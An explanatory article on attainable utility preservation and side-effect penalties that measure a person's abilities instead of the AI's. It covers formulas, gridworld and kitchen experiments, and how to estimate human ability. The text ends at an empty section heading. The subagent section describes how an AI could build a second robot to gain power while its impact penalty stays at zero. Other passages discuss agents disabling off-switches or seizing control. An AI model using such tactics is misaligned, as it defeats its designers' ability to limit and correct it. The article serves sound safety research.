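# Attainable utility preservation measured on a person's goals

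## Side-effect penalties and attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the unintended damage an AI system does while carrying out a task. A designer picks a set of goals other than the task, and the system loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. Alexander Turner proposed the method in 2018 as a graduate student at Oregon State University. A smaller body of work uses the same form of penalty but measures what a person could achieve instead of what the system could. This change affects nearly every part of the design. A program can compute fairly directly what it could achieve itself, but it has to estimate what a person could. People also usually welcome an increase in their own abilities, but may not welcome one in a machine's.

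### The side-effect problem

Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a cup from the far side of a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot earns reward only for delivering the cup. Walking around the vase takes longer, so the robot that has learned its task best knocks it over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem with a very similar example, a robot moving a box. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it, but the room also holds walls, sockets and furniture, and no designer will think of everything. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to protect the others, so the agent may cause great disruption for a very small gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues also suggested that this disruption would be bad on average, because the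 state of the world before the agent acts may already reflect what people prefer.

Coding agents now cause the same kind of side effects on ordinary computers. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) describes agents with shell access, which lets them run commands, move files and change permissions. These agents complete a harmless request but also delete unrelated files, weaken access controls or corrupt data, even with no attacker involved. The paper calls this "harmful success". The success is part of the danger because a user who got what they asked for has little reason to look for damage.

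One general remedy is to penalize impact itself instead of listing forbidden outcomes, but impact is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state. An agent under that penalty would also resist changes caused by nature or other people. Any such distance also depends on how the world is described, since a spinning fan can be described as either an unchanging object or a constantly changing one.

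*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 essay that introduced AUP, starts from the intuition that a bad impact is a loss of ability to achieve one's goals. AUP therefore does not measure impact by physical distance. By this standard, covering the planet in pink cars is worse than painting some cars pink, because painting a few leaves almost everything else possible.

### Values and Q-values

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some *state*, a full description of the situation, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state (perhaps with some randomness), and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action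 in every state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 four steps from now is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

The *value function* gives, for each state, the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there onward under some policy. The optimal value is this total under the best possible policy. A *Q-value* is the total the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2021), describes the Q-value of an action in a state as how well you can achieve your goal if you take that action there. Every value and Q-value is relative to a reward function, so the same spot in a room has one value for a robot rewarded for delivering cups and another for a robot rewarded for polishing the floor.

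*Attainable utility* is another name for optimal value, and the term applies to people as well as robots. It is the expected value someone would get for a given goal if they pursued it from their present situation. A robot on its way to fetch a cup has an attainable utility for polishing the floor, even if nobody ever asks it to polish anything. *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares the difference between actual and attainable utility to the difference between the dollars a person has and the dollars they could make within a year by acting optimally. An *auxiliary goal* is a goal that is used only to measure ability in this way and that nobody tells the AI to pursue.

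### The AUP penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the method its standard form. Write R for the reward the designer specified, s for the current state, a for an action the agent might take and ∅ for doing nothing. There are n auxiliary goals, and Q₁ to Qₙ are the agent's Q-values for them. The agent then learns from a modified reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

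(The paper writes plain sums above and below the line. Dividing both by n changes nothing and makes the averages visible.)

The expression inside the bars is the difference between how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a and how well it could do after doing nothing for one step. The bars discard the sign, so a gain in ability is penalized as much as an equal loss. Turner and colleagues counted gains because an agent that avoids being switched off gains ability by doing so. The numerator averages these absolute differences over the auxiliary goals. Doing nothing always has zero penalty, since the difference is then zero for every goal. Doing nothing is the *baseline* here, the situation that actions are compared with, and other baselines produce different behaviour.

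The denominator, or scale, is the agent's average attainable utility if it does nothing. The penalty needs a scale because the size of a Q-value is arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles the Q-values but doesn't change the best way to pursue the auxiliary goals, and without a scale it would also double the penalty. Designers may instead scale by the penalty for some mild reference action. The coefficient λ sets how much the scaled penalty weighs against the task. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as the designer's belief about how badly the specified reward might miss what people want. A designer can start with a high λ, which makes the agent do little, and lower it until the agent becomes useful.

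This example uses made-up numbers. The robot faces the vase, and the cup lies beyond it. Delivering the cup earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and λ is 0.67. The two auxiliary goals are carrying the vase to a shelf and reaching the door, and completing either earns a reward of 1. The table gives the Q-values of three actions for each goal. Each Q-value is 0.9 raised to the number of further steps the robot would need to complete the goal.

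| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Walk through the vase | Step aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shelf | 4 steps: 0.656 | impossible: 0 | 5 steps: 0.590 |
| Reach the door | 5 steps: 0.590 | 4 steps: 0.656 | 4 steps: 0.656 |

Walking through the vase changes the first goal by 0.656 and the second by 0.066, an average of 0.361. Dividing this by the scale, which is the average of the "wait" column (0.623), gives 0.579, and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.388. Stepping aside changes each goal by 0.066, one down and the other up, for a penalty of about 0.07. Without the absolute value, the two changes would cancel and its penalty would be zero.

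The robot's task is to deliver a cup. If it goes straight through the vase, delivery takes three more steps and is worth 0.729. The detour takes five and is worth 0.590, so without a penalty the robot breaks the vase. With the penalty, the short route is worth 0.341 and the detour about 0.52, so the robot goes around. Later steps on both routes add small penalties, but the detour is still worth more. Nobody told the robot that breaking vases is bad, although one of the auxiliary goals in this example involves the vase.

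In the environments that Turner and colleagues used, an episode usually ended when the agent reached its goal. The agent could then achieve nothing further, so all its auxiliary Q-values dropped to zero. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, their ratio was 1, and the formula gave a reward of 1 − λ for finishing the task. For any λ above 1 this reward was negative, and the agent was better off never finishing.

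### Relative reachability

AUP grew out of an earlier penalty that measured access to states. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) addresses a weakness in methods that penalize an agent for losing the ability to return to a reference state, such as the starting one. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases brings no greater penalty than breaking one.

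They illustrated the weakness with a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments. A box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right and leaves it movable. Neither push can be exactly undone, because even if the agent moves the box back, it ends up on the other side of it. A penalty on irreversibility alone therefore treats the two pushes alike, and in the experiments the agent took the shortest route.

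Krakovna and colleagues compared access to every state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the value of x to an agent that earns 1 for arriving at y, and it is close to 1 if y is near and 0 if the agent can never get there. *Relative reachability* compares the current state s with a baseline state s′ and averages the loss over all states z:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\max\big(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\big)$$

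Here |S| is the number of states. Pushing the box into the corner cuts off every state in which the box is somewhere else, while pushing it right cuts off fewer, so the corner push now gets the larger penalty. The "max" truncates the difference, so losing access to a state adds to the penalty and gaining access adds nothing. In the room with the vase, the same truncation would keep the 0.656 loss from walking through the vase and drop the 0.066 gain in reaching the door.

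Krakovna and colleagues use their measure as a penalty rather than a prohibition because some tasks require irreversible steps. A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking eggs, even to make an omelette. The reward for the omelette can outweigh a penalty, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase should not.

Relative reachability and AUP both take a list of things worth being able to do, compare how well the agent could do each of them now and at the baseline, and summarize the differences. Relative reachability's list consists of reaching each state, and it counts only losses. AUP allows any reward functions on the list and counts both gains and losses. If AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 otherwise, it measures reachability, provided the agent cannot come back to the state later in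 the same episode. If it also counts only losses, it is the same as relative reachability. The list and the changes counted can be chosen independently, and Krakovna and colleagues tried the combinations, including attainable utility with losses only.

Using AUP's more general list of goals also takes less computation. In its exact form, relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, or a million values for a world with a thousand states. Its authors conceded that this was intractable beyond gridworlds. AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary goal, and the designer chooses how many goals to include.

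### Why the AI's own abilities

The formula doesn't specify whose Q-values to use. *Towards a New Impact Measure* raised the option of using what humanity can attain, called it "pretty complicated", and used the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy, claiming that the agent also behaves better this way. This proxy doesn't require a model of any person. A learning agent already has a list of its own actions and a procedure for estimating Q-values, and it can run that procedure for the auxiliary goals alongside its task. Filan objected to Turner on AXRP that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss of ability that seems to matter is the owner's, who can no longer put the vase on the table. Turner agreed that ease of specification was a big part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities instead. He said that it is hard to quantify a human's action space and that he did not know how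 to deal with the problems that raises.

Turner and colleagues also argued that the proxy would protect people. They described reward design as a game played in rounds, in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers see what went wrong and write a better one. After the correction, a factory robot can do its job properly if its mistake was going to the wrong place, but not if it broke the expensive machinery. If the agent stays able to serve the correct goal, and people stay able to redirect it, an early mistake can do them only limited harm.

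The designers do not know the correct goal, so the auxiliary goals stand in for it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) expresses the hope that an agent that keeps its ability to optimize random goals also keeps its ability to optimize the right one. The intuition is that these abilities rise and fall together. A wrecked robot, for example, cannot do anything anyone wants from it. Turner told AXRP that he had no formal account of why this should hold when he wrote the 2019 paper.

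The argument assumes that people can redirect the agent and that the agent's ability to achieve a goal tracks theirs. Turner acknowledged on AXRP that the second assumption can fail, giving the example of a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

### The tests of 2019 and 2020

The early experiments test the use of random goals more than either of those assumptions. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, levels with a few dozen states at most, each with one side effect to avoid. They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random for each trial. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner in one level and walked into a pacing human in another. A planning agent with the full AUP penalty got the best available outcome in all five, though a variant that penalized only losses disabled its off-switch. Even five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues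 reasoned that if the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, they would have had to draw an enormous number of goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

In the level with a human, the human vanishes from the grid on contact. The agent avoids this because the disappearance would change what the agent itself could bring about, and it would avoid removing a piece of furniture for the same reason. It has no estimate of what the human is trying to do or could do.

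It was unclear whether random goals would still work in larger worlds, which might require far more of them. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested this in SafeLife, a game whose levels have billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, but none for green cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the level had run undisturbed.

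The experiment used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each frame into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose this reward with green cells in mind. The agent then learned a Q-function for it and trained on the task with the AUP penalty, this time without dividing the penalty by the scale.

On all four tasks, the penalized agent did less damage than an agent trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but no penalty. Its side effects were 28, 39 and 63 per cent of the unpenalized agent's on three tasks and about 75 per cent on the fourth. It earned more reward than the unpenalized agent on the first two tasks, less on the third and about as much on the fourth. The authors were surprised that a penalty could raise task reward, and suspected that it was somehow guiding the learning.

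The method was sensitive to its settings, though. When a random projection of the screen replaced the learned compression, side effects fell by almost half on one task and hardly at all on the others. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but here going from one to eight cut the reward on the tuning task from 30.9 to 0.2, and the authors could not explain why. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the reward to 3.2, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. On two of the tasks, a cruder penalty on any change to the cells since the start prevented more side effects than AUP did, but with somewhat lower reward.

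These results make a fair case that a penalty on changes in an agent's own abilities can protect things nobody listed, at least when the agent is close to them. However, the score counted green cells, and SafeLife contains no people whose abilities could be measured. The essay *Attainable Utility Preservation*, which recounts the gridworld and SafeLife work, includes a June 2021 note on where the proxy should fail. When a robot physically handles nearby objects, the side effects show up in its own auxiliary values, but effects on the other side of the world may not. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related point that AUP protects the agent's own options. The agent's attainable utility can also differ from a person's when both are nearby. If a robot puts the vase away on a shelf only it can reach, its owner's attainable utility for goals involving the vase falls,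 while the robot keeps nearly all of its own.

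## Measuring the person's ability instead of the AI's

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses a high shelf of this kind to explain why an agent should consider more than its own abilities. A tall robot that puts an object on the shelf can still use it later, but shorter people may struggle to. The paper's other example is a robot that keeps the screwdriver after finishing a job, which may suit the robot but not other people who need a screwdriver.

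A made-up example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the house has only one screwdriver and the auxiliary goal is to tighten a loose door handle. As before, finishing earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

| Attainable utility for tightening the handle | Screwdriver in the drawer | Robot keeps the screwdriver |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 5 steps: 0.590 | 3 steps: 0.729 |
| Owner | 4 steps: 0.656 | impossible: 0 |

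Keeping the screwdriver raises the robot's ability by 0.139 and lowers the owner's by 0.656. AUP would slightly penalize the robot's gain because it counts gains as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would be zero when measured on the robot.

To measure the owner, a designer can keep the structure of the AUP penalty and replace the AI's Q-values. Leaving out the scale, the penalty becomes

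$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|V^{H}_i(s_a)-V^{H}_i(s_\varnothing)\right|$$

where $V^H_i(x)$ is the person's attainable utility for goal i in situation x, $s_a$ is the situation after the AI takes action a, and $s_\varnothing$ is the situation after it does nothing. The formula uses values of situations because a Q-value belongs to whoever takes the action, and the person doesn't take the AI's actions.

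The case for this change goes back to Amodei and colleagues, who called side effects a proxy for what people care about, harm to others. If everyone likes a side effect, an agent has no reason to avoid it. Klassen and colleagues likewise argue that whether a change is good or bad depends on the people it affects. On this view, the agent's own options matter only as far as they indicate other people's options.

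### The kitchen experiment

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) compares the two measures directly. In a setting that resembles a shared student kitchen, one agent prepares a meal and a second agent then uses the kitchen. Only the first agent learns. The second stands in for a person and follows a fixed policy, and the first agent cannot control it or offer it incentives. Each agent loses 1 point for every action it takes.

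The first agent earns its ordinary reward r₁ at each step, and on its last step it also earns a reward for the situation it leaves behind:

$$r(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here s′ is the final situation, V is a value function that the next agent might have, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. On earlier steps the agent gets only the part before the plus sign. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. They set both to 1 in the kitchen example, so a step of the next agent's time counted as much as a step of the first agent's.

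The first agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues report in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version from 2021, that the environment had no randomness, γ was 1, and they repeated each experiment ten times. They trained the next agents beforehand and used the resulting value functions in the first agent's reward.

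The researchers compared this agent with two others. One considered only its own task. The other used the same formula, but its value functions described what it could do itself if it came back to carry out the next agent's task. This version was based on a 2020 method by Krakovna and colleagues.

The table gives the extra steps each agent needed, compared with doing its own task from the starting situation without considering anyone else. The first number in each cell is for the first agent, and the second is for the next agent. A negative number means the agent needed fewer steps, and ∞ means the next agent could not do its task.

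| What the first agent's reward counts | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Its own task and its own future ability | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Its own task and the next agent's ability | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the first agent takes ingredients from the fridge. If it leaves the door open, everything inside spoils and the next agent cannot cook. Closing the door takes one step. Both agents have the same abilities here, so measuring either one gives the same result.

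In Peanut, the first agent contaminates the kitchen while preparing food. One step of cleaning is enough for a cook without allergies, but the next agent has an allergy and needs a disinfected kitchen, which takes two steps. The agent that considered its own future ability stopped after one step, because it would only need a clean kitchen itself. This left the next agent no better off than if the first agent had done nothing. The agent that considered the next agent's ability took the second step too, which kept the next agent's task possible.

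In Salt, the next agent needs the salt shaker back on the shelves. The first agent is tall and can use the top shelf as easily as a lower one, so if it considers only its own future ability, it may put the salt at the top. The next agent is shorter, so salt on the top shelf delays it by a step. When the reward included the next agent's ability, the first agent put the salt where the next agent could reach it without delay.

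In Cookies, the next agent wants to bake, and the oven takes two steps to preheat. The first agent has no use for the oven, but it spends one step turning the oven on, which saves the next agent two steps. An agent that measures its own future ability also turns the oven on, because it too would need a hot oven to bake.

The agents in the last two rows of the table use the same formula and consider the same future tasks, so the experiment separates the question of whose ability counts from most other design choices. Their results match in Salad and Cookies, and differ in Peanut and Salt, where the two agents' abilities differ. The loss from measuring the wrong agent ranged from one step to the whole task.

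However, the experiment doesn't test how a penalty should treat gains, because the formula rewards them. It adds the next agent's value instead of subtracting a change in it, so the first agent scores higher by leaving the next one better off. In Cookies, the first agent loses 1 point by preheating and gains 2. If α₂ were below 0.5, preheating would not be worth the step. An AUP penalty on the next agent's ability would penalize preheating, but a penalty on losses alone would not.

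Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding gains in a second environment, a workshop where agents make boxes and share one key. At α₂ = 0, the first agent left without returning the key, so the next agent could not make its box. A small positive α₂ was enough to make the first agent return the key, with little or no loss of reward. At high values, the first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the next one, and the average reward of the two fell.

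Two other tests concern whose access an agent protects. In one, six agents enter from different places to play with a doll. An agent that considered only its own future left the doll by its own entrance, so that the doll would be nearby if the agent came back. When it counted all six agents equally, it left the doll as close as possible to most of them.

In the other test, an agent collects a package from a mail room and then has to store the only key. It can enter every room, but the five agents who may come later cannot. Its auxiliary reward was α₂ times the share of those five who could still get the key. With α₂ at 1, it left the key in the nearest storage place, which two of them could reach. At 5 it walked further, to a room open to four, and at 25 it walked further still, to the common area, which was open to everyone. Measuring a group's ability therefore doesn't guarantee that each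 member keeps it. At the two lower coefficients, the first agent saved itself some steps by leaving the key where some of the others couldn't get it.

The formula could also discourage the first agent from finishing its task, because the reward for the next agent's situation arrives only on the last step. If that reward is negative, the agent might put off the last step forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when γ is 1, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is sure to finish the task. Never finishing then adds up to an unlimited loss, which is worse than the finite loss from finishing. The kitchen meets these conditions, but a task that gives positive rewards along the way may not.

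The tests are small and use other programs in place of people. In the kitchen test, the first agent knows exactly what the next agent will try to do and what it can do, including that it has an allergy. Outside such an experiment, a designer would have to model what people can do, which the 2021 workshop paper does not attempt. If the value function were wrong, the agent could clean the kitchen, leave the allergen in place and still earn its full reward for being considerate.

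### Where the idea came from

Both of the 2022 papers, whose first authors were at the University of Toronto, credit Turner with informally discussing other agents' attainable utilities in 2019. *Be Considerate* lists the source as *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of essays on the forum LessWrong, where Turner posts as TurnTrout. One part of the sequence is about how agents affect each other (TurnTrout, 2019), but both papers cite the sequence as a whole.

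The sequence develops the 2018 essay's view that an impact is a change in what someone can achieve. On this view, rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach has no impact. Turner also passes on Filan's remark that people might work better in groups if each preserved what their teammates can achieve.

The agent Turner proposed in *Reframing Impact* measures its own abilities rather than other people's, and avoids gaining power. Turner conjectured that a badly specified goal usually leads to catastrophe because it gives the AI a reason to seek power. An agent without such a reason should mostly leave other people's attainable utilities alone.

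The Toronto researchers therefore adopted Turner's account of impact but dropped his proxy for it. The idea of measuring the person's ability is slightly older than the work they cite. *Towards a New Impact Measure* raised it in 2018 and set it aside. Klassen and McIlraith developed it for planning problems in a preliminary 2021 report, and the reinforcement-learning version followed later that year.

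### Growth in the AI's power

Unlike a measure of people's abilities, the original AUP penalty applies directly to increases in the AI's ability to achieve its own goals, whether or not anyone has suffered from them yet. In a later comment on his 2018 essay, Turner called power-seeking the worst part of goal-directed agency. He reasoned that, unless an AI has an evil goal, its only apparent incentive to hurt people is to become more able to achieve its own goals.

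A reader of the 2018 essay asked Turner whether the penalty might favour an agent seizing control before people shut it in a box, since the box would take away most of its abilities. Turner replied that seizing control would incur the larger penalty. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, and an agent that does nothing ends up in the box. Under a human-measured penalty, the penalty for seizing control would depend only on how much it changed what people could achieve.

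An AI that gains power would often greatly reduce a person's attainable utility for most goals, because people and machines compete for many of the same things, including money, land and electricity. But some kinds of power take nothing from people at first. An AI might copy itself onto idle servers, learn to find flaws in software, or duplicate a storeroom key while the owner keeps the original. The owner can still do everything they could before, so a penalty based on the person's ability may be zero at every step. The original penalty, based on the AI's ability, would apply to the duplicate key as soon as it brought new goals within the AI's reach.

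Whether the human-measured penalty is zero depends on how the designer predicts the AI will behave later. A person's attainable utility is an expectation about the future, including what the AI will do. If the designer predicts that the AI will use the duplicate key to empty the storeroom, the owner's attainable utility falls as soon as the AI makes the key. If the designer predicts that the AI will do nothing after making the key, the key doesn't affect the penalty until the AI uses it. By then the AI may be powerful enough to do a great deal of damage at once, and the penalty restrains it only if the penalty for that damage exceeds the reward for the task.

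The kitchen experiment could not reveal this problem because the next agent acts only after the first has finished, when any power the first agent had gained would have no further use. An AI that lives alongside a person could keep using the power it gains. A designer could cap the AI's own power as well as protect the person's, but the cap would bring back the measurement of the AI's power that the human version replaced.

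AUP has to count gains in the AI's ability to penalize it for disabling its off-switch. A penalty based on the person's ability can discourage this even if it counts only losses, because the person loses the ability to stop the AI. This requires at least one auxiliary goal that depends on the person being able to turn the AI off.

### The subagent argument

The original penalty may also limit the AI's power less than it seems to. Turner claimed in his 2018 essay that creating a powerful successor would have about as much impact as being that successor. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. He wrote that, in many circumstances, an AI under an attainable-utility penalty can build a second agent, or *subagent*, without incurring the penalty. The subagent can then become very powerful while the penalty stays at zero.

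Armstrong illustrated this in a gridworld. The AI's task is to get a robot onto a blue button, and its one auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button eight moves away. Parts for a second robot lie beside the AI. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the AI's attainable utility for the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step, as in the standard version of AUP.

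The AI first puts the parts together without moving further from the red button, so its attainable utility stays the same. It then programs the second robot to wait for two turns and watch. If the AI sets off for the red button, the second robot must help or hinder it just enough to keep the AI's attainable utility unchanged. If the AI does anything else, the second robot can do anything. Finally, the AI gives the second robot its legs and switches it on. This also incurs no penalty, because the AI would still do exactly as well as before if it went for the red button.

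From then on, the AI does nothing, which never incurs a penalty, and the second robot can go anywhere. The trick works because the measure depends on what would happen if the AI pursued the red button. The AI never does, so the second robot never has to keep its promise.

To avoid the penalty, the AI has to give up full control of the second robot, its subagent. If it could command the robot, the robot's abilities would count as its own and the penalty would apply. This restriction does little to protect other people from the robot.

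Armstrong's argument concerns the AI's own attainable utility, and neither Toronto paper includes an agent that can build another, so applying the argument to a person's attainable utility requires inference. One part of the trick stops working. To keep the penalty at zero, the AI would have to program the second robot to respect the person's attempts to reach a goal. People do pursue their goals, and when the person does, the second robot has to act on that programming.

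The AI doesn't have to preserve the person's ability to achieve goals that the person is not pursuing at that moment. Suppose the person could walk to either a workbench or a garden gate, each eight steps away, and reaching each one is an auxiliary goal. The AI builds a second robot that waits two turns, then locks the gate for good unless the person is heading for it.

When the AI switches the robot on, the owner's attainable utility is about 0.43 for both goals, because the measure assumes the owner sets off at once. The owner happens to be walking to the workbench, so the robot locks the gate, and the owner's attainable utility for reaching the workbench drops to zero. By then the AI is doing nothing, so the gate is locked on both sides of the comparison and the penalty is zero.

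So the subagent trick still works in a weaker form when the penalty measures the person's ability, at least if it compares each action with one step of inaction. The owner can still pursue their current goal but can lose the ability to pursue others. Comparing the present with a world in which the AI had never acted works better, because the penalty then counts the locked gate as a loss of 0.43 and keeps counting it while the AI stands still. An AI that could foresee this would have a reason not to build the robot.

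The same baseline does not fix the original penalty. In Armstrong's gridworld, the second robot can act freely in many ways as long as the AI's own attainable utility stays at its starting level. A version that penalized only losses of the AI's ability worked better when the AI had to give its own legs to the second robot, because the AI could then no longer walk to the red button itself. Keeping the person's ability at its starting level for every auxiliary goal is much closer to what the designer wanted.

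Measuring a person's ability requires the program to identify the person correctly. One commenter on Turner's 2018 essay imagined a subagent that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as people would have. A correct measure of human ability would then fall to zero for every goal, because dead people can't achieve anything. But a program that recognizes people only by their behaviour might count the robots as people and measure no drop in ability.

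## How a person's attainable utility is estimated

To penalize changes in a person's ability, a program needs a number for each goal, the person's attainable utility. It has to work this out from four inputs: a set of goals, a weight for each goal, a model of what the person would do in pursuit of each one, and a prediction of what the AI will do meanwhile. Turner writes the model of the person as a *human policy function*, pol, which takes a goal P and returns the policy the person would follow if P were their goal. The person's attainable utility for P in state s is then

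$$V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P),\,\pi_{\text{AI}}}(s)$$

This is the value of goal P, starting from s, when the person follows pol(P) and the AI follows its own policy, $\pi_{\text{AI}}$. P appears twice because it is used both to score the outcome and to determine the person's policy. The AI's policy doesn't depend on P, since the AI doesn't know which goal the person has. The person can therefore do well for many conflicting goals only if their own actions still affect the outcome.

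### Choosing the goals

Some goals don't belong in the set. Turner points out that any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, and most designers would want an AI to get in the way of someone whose goal was torture. But a designer who picks goals by hand has to foresee some of what matters, and side-effect penalties were meant to reduce the need for such foresight.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid picking particular goals. Their AI tries to increase people's power instead of being penalized for changing it, but it needs the same estimate of what people can achieve. They treat a goal as a set of states a person might want the world to be in. "Have the storeroom open", for example, is the set of all states where the storeroom is open. They require only that every possible state belongs to at least one goal, so the AI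 needs no data about what a particular person wants.

A designer still has to decide how finely to divide the states into goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, decided against making each final state a separate goal, partly because adding detail to the model of the world would then add goals. Suppose a model first records only that a cup is on the table, and a later version distinguishes ten positions for it. With one goal per state, the cup accounts for ten goals instead of one, although the person can do nothing new with it.

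Random goals worked well when AUP measured the AI's own abilities, and in the gridworlds as few as five were enough, but it's not clear that they would work for a person. A learning agent can train on any reward function and find out how well it can do. But most random reward functions describe things that no person has ever tried to achieve, so there is no record of how people would pursue them, and the designer has to invent pol(P). Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised a related concern that abstract measures of control might respond to features of the world that people have no interest in controlling.

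### Weights and scales

The AUP penalty gives every auxiliary goal the same weight. Heitzig and Potham also treat goals equally, but they combine them differently. They write C for a person's capability to reach a goal, which is roughly the probability of reaching it, reduced for delay. A person's power, measured in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where the sum runs over all goals g, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable options. They suggest setting ζ to 2. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain then has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Someone who has only a one-in-two chance at each of four goals has 0 bits, because each goal contributes a quarter and the total is 1.

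The logarithm makes a loss count for more when a person has few options. If a person has eight goals they are certain to be able to achieve and loses one, their power falls from 3 bits to 2.81. If they have only two such goals, losing one reduces their power from 1 bit to 0.

A designer who knows something about what people want could weight the goals by how likely they are. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum with an average over the AI's changing beliefs about the person's goals. An AI that updates those beliefs quickly behaves more like an assistant serving the goal it thinks the person has, while one that never updates them keeps all options open equally.

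Weights also have to correct for differences in scale, since one person's rewards may run into the thousands while another's stay below ten. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and say that suitable weights may be hard to find. Heitzig and Potham avoid it by measuring every capability as a probability from 0 to 1, so that nobody's enormous rewards can dominate the total. But a probability doesn't measure how much a goal matters, so losing access to a storeroom lowers the total by the same amount whether the room holds paint or someone's medicine.

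In a small experiment, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied how much weight one agent gives another. Three agents take turns walking to an exit, losing 1 point per step. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The first agent walks through the garden if it gives the owner no weight and goes around if the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path.

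### The changed door code

The third input, the model of the person, is the hardest to supply. The simplest model assumes that the person acts optimally, as AUP assumes of the AI, but this assumption can hide serious damage.

Suppose the AI resets the three-digit code on a storeroom lock to one drawn at random from the 1,000 possibilities and doesn't tell the owner. The lock allows one attempt before it shuts for good. The owner's goal is to open the door, which is worth 1, and there is no discounting.

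| Model of the owner | Before the reset | After the reset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knows only the old code | 1 | 0.001 | −0.999 |

An optimal policy picks the best action in every state. If the new code is 427, the optimal policy types 427 and opens the door, so the penalty for the reset is zero. The actual owner has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the code, so their loss is close to the largest possible.

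The owner could reason flawlessly and still be locked out, because they lack information. Even if they could try as many codes as they liked, with each attempt taking one step and γ at 0.9, their attainable utility would fall from 0.9 to about 0.009.

An older measure, *empowerment*, also does not change after the reset. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Typing a code either opens the door or leaves it shut, so the owner's empowerment is 1 bit both before and after the reset. Heitzig and Potham note that this measure in effect describes fully rational people.

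A model that overrates people therefore makes the AI look safer than it is. Turner observes that if people were far more intelligent than they are, even switching on a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might not reduce their abilities much. Underrating people can also lower the penalty. If the owner is modeled as unable to work the lock even with the original code, the owner's estimated ability is zero before and after the reset, and the AI can change the code without penalty.

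### Side effects on knowledge and belief

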